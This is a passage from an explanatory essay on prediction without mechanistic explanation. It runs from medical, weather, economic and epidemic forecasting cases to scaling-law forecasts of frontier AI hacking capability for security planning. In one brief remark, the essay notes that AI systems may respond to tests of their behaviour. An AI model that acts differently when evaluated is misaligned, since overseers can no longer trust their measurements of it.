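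Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home but only 8% die in intensive care (these figures are invented). About 11% of all patients in the dataset died, so a model that correctly predicts 8% for asthmatics ranks them as safer than average. A hospital that followed this ranking would send them home, where 25% would die. The model predicts the death rate with intensive care, but the hospital needs to know the rate without it to decide whether to send them home.

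The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients, although the neural networks were more accurate. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women.

They had reason to worry. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that people can read term by term:

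g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The function g converts the probability of death to a scale on which the contributions add up. The fitted model had 46 curves and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all of them. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had missed it.

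The readable model had an AUC of 0.857 on this dataset, slightly above a much less readable random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). This supports Rudin's view, at least for tables of medical measurements. An expert could also repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive.

The researchers had to see what the forecasting model had learned and know how hospitals treated the patients in the data, but none of this required an explanation of how pneumonia kills. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and for that the low risk of asthmatics is correct. The researchers might well have found the asthma problem without seeing inside the model, by asking whether the data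 fitted the decision, but the history of chest pain is a less obvious place to look.

### Sepsis alerts

In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London points to decades of research in which simple algorithms often beat clinicians at specific diagnostic and predictive tasks. He calls for rigorous independent testing of the new systems so that doctors don't have to rely on developers' claims about accuracy. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis before it had undergone much independent testing.

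Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that calculates a risk score from a patient's records every 15 minutes, so hospitals can alert staff when the score is high. The first version was a regression formula with fixed weights, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. This kind of model is simple, but Epic's was proprietary.

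*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the alerts, about 12%, were right, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and these patients had the most to gain from an alert.

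Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's choice of target. The company identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore good at predicting sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Its inputs even included antibiotics, which clinicians give once they suspect sepsis. When the Michigan researchers ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened, most of the model's apparent skill disappeared. Other hospitals got very different results with the same formula. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives published AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

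In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which is harder to interpret because it combines many decision trees. The new version uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and it did better at every site. Epic greatly improved its forecasts without a new explanation of how sepsis develops.

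To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to send an alert when the model's score reached 14 out of 100, and another when it reached 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore miss many patients or send staff too many alerts. Even with the right cut-off, between 74% and 87% of patients with an alert didn't have sepsis.

The alerts could also have affected the test results, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a doctor to do both. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch to the new model, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died, so their results don't show whether accurate predictions led to better health, a gap that Hatherley and colleagues point out.

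### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the best case for prediction without explanation, because the competing mechanistic model is excellent. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which calculates from the laws of physics how air, heat and moisture will move. In February 2025 ECMWF put a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily use beside it. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts a later one, including temperature and wind. It learned to do this from past weather data, without being programmed with the equations of motion.

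When the network launched, ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that, for most variables, this statistical model's errors were 5 to 15% lower than those of the IFS, a mechanistic model that scientists have refined for decades.

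ECMWF kept both the network and its physics-based system. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version of the network, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF noted in its newsletter that this version did worse than the physics-based ensemble at some heights in the upper atmosphere. The new version also used a coarser grid, with a spacing of 31 kilometres rather than 9, and ECMWF still called the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail.

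The network also depends on physics for its data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that networks of this kind mostly learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that the IFS helps to produce. When ECMWF added physical constraints to the network, its rain forecasts improved substantially. People who cite weather forecasting as a success of pure prediction should mention that the network learned from a physics-based model.

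A network that learned from past weather might do badly when the temperature exceeds the local record, and researchers disagree about whether it does. This matters for AI safety because developers most want to know about capabilities that no earlier model had. A global study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models underestimated how often heat records would fall and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, arguing that such studies compared two different kinds of forecast.

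Developers train many AI weather models to output a single number with the smallest possible squared error. If Y is the actual temperature and a is the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

Var(Y) doesn't depend on the forecast a, so expected squared error is lowest when a is the average, E[Y]. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 40 degrees and a 90% chance of 30. The average is 31, so the network outputs 31 even if its estimated probabilities are correct. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes produce 40. The physics-based model then appears better at forecasting records, though it may contain no more information about them.

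Wessel and colleagues therefore compared forecasts that give a full range of probabilities. They counted a record whenever a land temperature in 2022 exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for the AI model WeatherGen. On three-day forecasts of whether a record would occur, the AI models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than that of the IFS. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the IFS predicted and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext2 predicted (a ratio of 1 would be perfect).

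Much of the physics-based model's error came from a bias that statistical correction could reduce. Weather services routinely correct its output using past errors, and after such a correction only 9 to 16% of records were hotter than every forecast. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, and their probabilities were still less accurate than the AI models'.

The study is a preprint about heat in a single year. The record temperatures it examines are also fairly mild extrapolations. A temperature that is new for northern England in July may be ordinary in central France, and a network trained on global data may have learned about such heat from France. AI developers have no comparable data if their next model is more capable than every earlier one.

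### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Governments use economic forecasts to change the economy, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British unemployment with wage growth from 1861 to 1957, and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve relating American unemployment to inflation, and estimated that 3% unemployment would come with inflation of 4 to 5% a year.

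A government could use the curve to decide how much inflation to accept in return for more jobs. Samuelson and Solow warned that the curve might shift in the long run, and historians disagree about how closely governments followed it. The curve worked well for some years. American unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was about 9%, although the old curve predicted very low inflation at such high unemployment.

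Higher oil prices were partly responsible, but Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown in 1967, before they rose. The great defender of prediction got there by asking why wages respond to unemployment. He reasoned that workers and firms care about what wages will buy, so they take expected inflation into account when they agree on pay. A simple version of his idea is

π = πᵉ − b · (u − u*)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, u is unemployment, u* is the rate at which inflation stays as expected, and b measures how strongly prices respond.

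Suppose, for illustration, that b = 1, u* = 5.5%, and people expect no inflation because there has hardly been any. A government that pushes unemployment down to 3.5% gets inflation of 2%. The next year people expect 2%, so the same unemployment rate brings 4%, and the year after that 6%. A curve fitted to the earlier data would predict 2% every year, which is right only for the first year, because the relationship in those data held only while nobody tried to exploit it.

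Robert Lucas turned this into a general criticism in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He wrote an economic model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, θ stands for the fitted constants and ε is chance. Analysts used such models to compare policies by changing x and leaving θ alone. Lucas objected that θ depends on how people respond to the government's usual way of acting. If the government adopts a new rule, people change their behaviour and θ changes too, so data from the old rule can't provide the constants for the new one. He accepted that the same models might be good at short-term forecasting, but thought that this success had no bearing on whether they could evaluate policies.

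The usual remedy is to model people's goals and constraints, which should stay the same when policy changes. Friedman's success supports this approach, but extra structure doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In 1972 the economist Charles Nelson compared a large model of the American economy, with separate equations for different sectors, with simple formulas that extended each series from its own past. The formulas were more accurate overall on data that hadn't been used to fit either them or the model.

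### Google Flu Trends

Google's attempt to track influenza failed even though it passed an out-of-sample test. American health authorities publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but they need a week or two to collect the reports. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*, selected the 45 queries whose frequency best matched these figures from 50 million common searches. Their model used these queries to estimate the current level of flu within about a day, so that officials and doctors could respond sooner. On held-out data, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

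The model then missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the normal season. After Google revised it, the model began to overestimate flu levels. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the official level.

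With 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, Google was bound to find some queries that tracked the flu by chance. Searches about high school basketball, for example, also peak in winter. Google was also changing the search engine that supplied the forecast's data. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, which could increase flu-related searches even if no more people were ill.

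Lazer and colleagues tried a simpler method, projecting forward from official figures that were a couple of weeks old. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two cut the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information. The model that beat Google's had no account of how flu spreads either, so the case mostly shows the need to check and update models. Google's errors did little direct harm because the official reports continued. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

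### COVID-19 forecasts

In March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and the demand for hospital beds. Its inputs were death counts from places where the epidemic had started earlier, above all Wuhan, and the dates on which governments imposed restrictions. The White House used the forecasts in its public briefings, and hospitals could use them to plan for beds and ventilators. IHME fitted cumulative deaths D at time t with the curve

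D(t) = (p / 2) · [1 + erf(α · (t − β))]

where p is the final number of deaths relative to the population, α is the speed of the rise, β is the date of the peak in daily deaths, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. Daily deaths under this formula form a symmetric bell, so they have to fall after the peak as fast as they rose before it. Nothing in the formula represents infection.

IHME first forecast about 81,000 American deaths from COVID-19 over four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000. In early April it lowered the central figure to about 60,000 by August. The country passed 60,000 before the end of April and had more than 150,000 deaths by early August, because daily deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked the early forecasts for individual states one day ahead and found that as many as 70% of the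 actual counts fell outside IHME's 95% ranges, when only 5% should have. In May IHME switched to a model that included transmission and raised its forecast for early August from about 72,000 deaths to about 134,000.

Mechanistic epidemic models follow people as they become infected, infect others and recover. The most influential came from Imperial College London, where Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated contacts in homes, schools and workplaces. They estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if nobody did anything. Britain went into lockdown a week after they published. Unlike IHME's curve, the model could compare the results of different policies. But because people did react, nobody can check the 2.2 million estimate against an outcome.

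Mechanistic models also have a weakness in forecasting, because their users must estimate how often people will meet next month. That depends on laws, fear and fatigue, which the biology of the virus doesn't determine. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of American research groups, some from mechanistic models and others from purely statistical ones. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 27 of the models in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*. A third of them were no more accurate than a naive baseline that roughly carried the latest weekly count forward.

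The Hub also combined the submissions into an ensemble, which was the most consistently accurate forecast from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble does not explain the epidemic, since its members disagree about how it works, but their errors partly cancel out. It was still much more accurate at short range, and the models' errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. A hospital could use these forecasts to decide next week's staffing, but they were not very reliable for government plans covering the next half-year.

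### What separates the cases

Predictive models did well in these cases when they had many repeated outcomes to learn from, fast feedback, a stable process, a target that didn't respond to the forecast, and users who could tolerate a single error. The table gives a rough judgement of each case. Its last row covers forecasts of test scores for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

| Case | Many outcomes | Fast feedback | Stable process | Target unaffected by forecast | Single errors tolerable |
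|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trials allow for this | Mostly |
| Pneumonia risk | Yes | Yes | Not if care changes | No | No |
| Sepsis alerts | Yes | Yes | Differs by hospital | No | Partly |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Phillips curve | No | No | No | No | No |
| Google Flu Trends | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| COVID-19 deaths | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
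| Frontier AI test scores | Partly | Partly | Doubtful | Depends on the decision | Only if too high |

A weather service gets new outcomes every day from thousands of places. AI developers have plenty of scores from small or old models, but only a handful of new frontier models appear each year. Suppose a forecasting method has made ten independent forecasts for frontier models without a serious error. A method that fails 26% of the time would still do this in about one case in 20, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 300 successes in a row. Even that record would cover only test scores, and there is no series of past outcomes for fitting or checking forecasts of catastrophes caused by AI.

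A developer can check a prediction of a model's score as soon as training ends. This feedback comes much more slowly than feedback on a three-day weather forecast, but soon enough to correct the prediction method before the next model. Predictions of harm are harder to check, because a theft or an attack may come to light months later or never, and a long period without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried yet.

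The process behind AI capabilities changes more often than the physics of the atmosphere. Developers introduce new training methods and tools, and each change can make a fitted curve less accurate, as Google's search suggestions did with its flu model. The relationship between compute and loss may be more stable than the one between loss and a dangerous skill, just as the Hub's models were more reliable for next week than for 20 weeks ahead. Forecasters can't assume that either relationship is stable, but they can check whether a curve fitted to older models still fits newer ones.

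Whether the target responds to a forecast depends on the decision being made. Security planning doesn't change what is being forecast, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the rain, but a legal compute threshold can, because developers can train their models to stay below it. AI systems may also respond to tests of their behaviour, which a storm or a pneumonia patient's blood count can't do.

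A developer that overestimates the danger once will spend too much on security and lose time, which is a real loss but a tolerable one. If it underestimates the danger and a thief copies the weights, a better forecast next time won't get them back. ECMWF can use its neural network every day partly because it can issue a better forecast the day after a bad one, and because its physics-based system still runs alongside it.

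## Predicting a model's capability from compute, loss and benchmark scores

AI developers can forecast what a frontier model will be able to do by training small models and extrapolating from them. Forecasters usually fit a power law that predicts a model's loss from its compute, then an S-shaped curve that predicts its score on a set of tasks from its loss. Newer methods use data from thousands of published models, or use a neural network to make the forecast. Researchers have tested these methods on ordinary benchmarks, such as exam questions and coding problems, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they forecast dangerous skills.

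### A worked extrapolation

The developer that expects its next model to solve 62 of 100 hacking tasks could have reached this forecast in two steps (all the numbers are invented). It first measures the task loss of its existing models, which is their loss on the text of correct solutions to the tasks. Suppose the best-fitting power law is

L(C) = 0.40 + 0.60 · C^(−0.15)

where C is compute relative to the developer's current model. The next model will use ten times as much, so its predicted loss is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.708 ≈ 0.825.

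The S-shaped curve is usually a logistic function:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k · (L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above that score, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The shape makes sense because weak models can only guess and strong ones can't exceed full marks. Guessing doesn't solve hacking tasks, so b = 0 and a = 1. With k = 10 and L₀ = 0.875, the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62.

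| Compute relative to the current model | Task loss | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 22 |
| 10 (forecast) | 0.82 | 62 |

The loss falls smoothly, while the score stays near zero and then climbs fast. The scores of the two smallest models alone would have given little reason to expect a score of 62.

The same steepness magnifies errors in the predicted loss. If the loss is 0.07 higher than predicted, the score falls to about 45, and if it is 0.07 lower, the score rises to about 77. That spans nearly all of the developer's 80% range. The curve is also uncertain. With k = 6.25 and L₀ = 0.8 the forecast is 46 tasks, and with k = 12.5 and L₀ = 0.9 it is 72, yet both curves match the current model's 22. For the old model with a tenth of the compute, the first curve implies 6 tasks and the second implies 1, and the observed score of 2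 is compatible with either. The security staff think a thief would want a model that solves 70, so their decision could depend on whether the old model solved a few more or fewer tasks.

### GPT-4's advance forecasts

In the best-known success of this approach, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using partial results.

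OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the formula

−E[ log(pass rate) ] = α · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are fitted constants. The company sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the others did almost as well, mainly except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 fell short.

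This out-of-sample test covered a huge range of compute, but the company left out the 15 hardest problems because smaller models solved them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. A developer worried about hacking cares most about tasks that no small model has solved, and the method has no pass rates to fit for those tasks. The average logarithm of the pass rates also differs from the average pass rate. Pass rates of 90% and 10% average 50%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%.

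OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's formula to repeated attempts:

−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k) / C^(α(k))

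Here pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All three constants may change with k, so a curve fitted to pass@1 doesn't forecast pass@100. If a model solves a hacking task in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a thief who runs it 100 times has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of at least one success.

### Controlled training and published models

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) carried out an open version in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights), using the same architecture and data mix as two target models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets, and the larger target used about 200 times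 the compute of the largest small model.

A developer can spend the same compute on a larger network or on more text, and the two choices may produce different results. Bhagia and colleagues therefore predicted task loss from both:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are fitted constants. They then converted the loss to accuracy with a logistic curve. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points. Averaged over all eight, the error was about 4 points, and on the hard science questions of ARC-Challenge the forecasts were off by about 17% of the true score.

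When the researchers tried to predict accuracy from size and data in a single step, the average error rose above 30 points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more favorable to such direct fits, finding that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when the training recipe is fixed. These conflicting results are a reason to try several formulas before trusting any of them.

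Bhagia and colleagues also proposed that, before training the large model, developers check how much a small model's loss on a benchmark varies between its last few saved copies, as a warning sign. Over ten benchmarks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting accuracy from loss. Much of that correlation comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the published values is only about 0.33, so low variation is weak evidence that the prediction will be accurate.

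In a controlled series like this one, researchers vary the model's size and training time and keep the rest of the recipe the same. The fitted curve therefore estimates the effect of more compute, at least under that recipe. Like a randomised trial of lithium, it supports a causal claim without an account of the mechanism.

Fits to published models don't isolate the effect of compute, because companies that use more compute also tend to have better data, newer methods and more skilled staff. Suppose one company's model scores 40 on a benchmark and a richer company's model, with ten times the compute and cleaner data, scores 60. Fitting a curve of score against compute means attributing the whole 20-point difference to compute. If the extra compute produced only 12 of those points, the first company would score 52 if it multiplied its compute by ten and kept its old data. The curve may still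 predict well for the next company that improves everything at once, but it is a poor guide to the effect of changing compute alone, for example through a legal limit.

### Why the step from loss to accuracy fails

Researchers generally agree that loss is predictable, but they have had much more trouble predicting accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the trouble to the way benchmarks score multiple-choice questions. It analyzes the results of five model families on twelve benchmarks, question by question.

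A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Multiple-choice scoring takes the probability of the correct answer, rescales it so that the probabilities of the listed answers add up to 1, and awards a point if the correct answer has the highest probability. The researchers measured how closely each of these quantities followed compute. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the raw probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true for only 40%, and awarding points weakened the relationship further.

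The probability a model gives the right answer doesn't determine whether it gets a multiple-choice question right, because that also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 gets the point if three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not if a single wrong answer has 0.6. A larger model can even have a lower loss than a smaller one and get wrong a question the smaller one got right. This happens if, for example, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

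Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers affects the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score changes gradually, but switching to it didn't restore the relationship with compute, because it also depends on the wrong answers. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately. They found that wrong answers tend to become more probable together with right ones, but the spread was so wide that such forecasts may not be feasible.

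Hacking tasks aren't multiple choice, so this explanation doesn't apply to them directly. Success on them is also hard to predict because a long attack requires many steps to go right. If a task has 50 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 61%. A forecast that is off by 4 percentage points on the reliability of each step could therefore be off by more than 50 points on the task's success rate. Real AI agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which makes their success rate less sensitive to the reliability of each step.

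In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the remaining tasks, performance worsened as loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

The standard was strict because the researchers looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted a flat stretch followed by a jump as irregular, although a logistic curve might fit it once the jump had been observed. Such a fit is little help to a forecaster who has data only from the flat stretch, as in the worked example.

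Lourie and colleagues also found that a published curve may not hold in a different setup. On the question-answering task CoQA, models trained on the RedPajama text collection appeared to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another; the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that investigators have to check for a regular trend in their own setup, though they allow that better methods may solve the problem.

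Some of the trouble may come from using the wrong kind of loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 18 reasoning models on hard benchmarks without running the benchmarks. Loss on general web text gave a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. They then measured how well each model predicted, word by word, worked solutions written by three stronger AI models. A weighted combination of these measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights. In a separate experiment, a similar measure roughly halved the error of accuracy forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute.

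The idea behind the method is that a model may assign a high probability to each step of a solution before it can produce the whole solution. A developer could apply this to hacking by asking experts to write out attacks, then testing whether successive models assign the steps higher and higher probabilities while their scores are still zero. Patel and colleagues didn't test this use, which would miss any attack the experts hadn't thought of.

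### Capability boundaries

A thief could tune a stolen model for hacking, so the developer needs to know how good the model could become in skilled hands. The average score of similar models understates this. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimate a "capability boundary" from thousands of published models. For each benchmark, the boundary is the score that 98% of tuned models stay at or below, given the compute that went into the underlying base model. In statistical terms, this is the 0.98 quantile. They describe it with the curve

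q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + β·z)))

where z is the base-ten logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, H is its height, and a and β set its position and slope. To fit it, they penalise errors unequally. A score one point above the curve costs 0.98 and a score one point below costs 0.02, so the best-fitting curve settles where about 2% of the scores lie above it. (In practice they use a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.) At 10²⁴ floating-point operations, their curves give attainable scores of about 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark.

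Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by dividing the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That result is less precise than it sounds. If the share is 96%, 4% of the models exceed the boundary instead of the intended 2%, and these are the models that matter most for safety. The error in the other direction can't be more than 2 points, because the share can't exceed 100%. Over all six benchmarks, a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Compute improved the forecast, but much of the apparent accuracy arose because nearly all models lie below any high line.

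Mathematics was the clearest exception, because newer models scored above the old boundary. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data covers. Part of the rise may reflect extra compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text. But a developer that relied on the early estimate would have badly underestimated later models of this size, and a formula with compute as its only input would not have revealed the error.

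The researchers also limited the main test over time to models whose compute lay within the range of the earlier period, "to avoid extrapolation". This is reasonable for testing whether a boundary remains valid as training methods improve, but it is a serious limitation for safety decisions. The developer in the example plans to use ten times the compute of any model it has trained, and if no one else has used that much either, its next model will lie outside the range of the data. The forecast will then depend heavily on the curve's ceiling, y₀ + H, which the data may barely constrain if no model has come near it.

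Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, that were missing from the leaderboard. The old boundaries stayed above the best scores, with exceptions mainly on MATH. But these models have openly available weights, and the strongest companies mostly keep theirs private. For private frontier models with known compute, the researchers showed that the same shape of curve fits scores on a set of graduate-level science questions. Such a fit is weaker evidence than a forecast of later models.

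### A neural network as the forecaster

Using a logistic curve means assuming that performance on every task follows the same general shape. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption and trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the rest of a training run from its beginning. NeuNeu makes a forecast in four steps.

1. The researchers run the partly trained language model on about 256,000 words of text and record the probability that it gave to each word.
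2. One part of NeuNeu compresses these probabilities into a short list of numbers.
3. NeuNeu also receives the language model's past scores on the task, the amount of compute between them, and the amount of compute until the point to be forecast.
4. A second part combines all of this and outputs five percentiles for the future score. The middle one is the forecast, and the 10th and 90th form an 80% range.

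Recording the probability a model gives each word preserves information that averaging the loss removes. A model that gives two words in a text probabilities of 50% each has almost the same average loss on them as a model that gives them 90% and 28%, but the two models may have learned different things.

Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, using each run's history of scores on 66 tasks. They tested it on other runs, including runs of models from another family with up to 12 billion parameters and of a model with a different kind of architecture. For each test run, NeuNeu used the scores from the first 20% of training to forecast the rest.

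NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve. The logistic curve had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the outcomes, so they were only slightly too narrow. In predicting which of two training runs would end with the better score on a task, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curve 63.7%. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks that the researchers had withheld from its training.

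This is strong evidence that a forecasting model can predict capabilities better when it doesn't rely on a simple formula. But Hu and colleagues found that about 90% of the improvement came from combining a flexible network with scores from early in the training run, and only about 10% from the probabilities of individual words. NeuNeu's main advantage is its access to those early scores.

A developer can't use this advantage before training starts. If training takes six months, the first 20% takes about five weeks, and the developer could use NeuNeu to revise its original forecast only after that. That might still leave time to strengthen security. The evidence is also limited for this purpose because the test models were small by frontier standards and all 66 tasks required choosing between given answers, whereas a hacking agent has to write and run code. Early scores of zero on a difficult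 task would also give NeuNeu much less information than gradually rising scores.

NeuNeu is also a black box to reviewers, unlike the logistic curve. Hu and colleagues suggest studying what the network has learned in order to find better formulas.

### Hidden factors and task demands

Forecasters can also predict a score on one benchmark from scores on others. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, so a few numbers per model can summarise a large table of results:

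score of model m on benchmark j ≈ w_j1 · f_m1 + w_j2 · f_m2 + …

Each f is a hidden factor that measures the model's strength in some respect, and each w is that factor's weight on the benchmark. Statisticians estimate both from the table of scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) uses such factors to build scaling laws from models that other people had trained. This avoids the cost of training a controlled series of models, but it has the weakness of all fits to published models.

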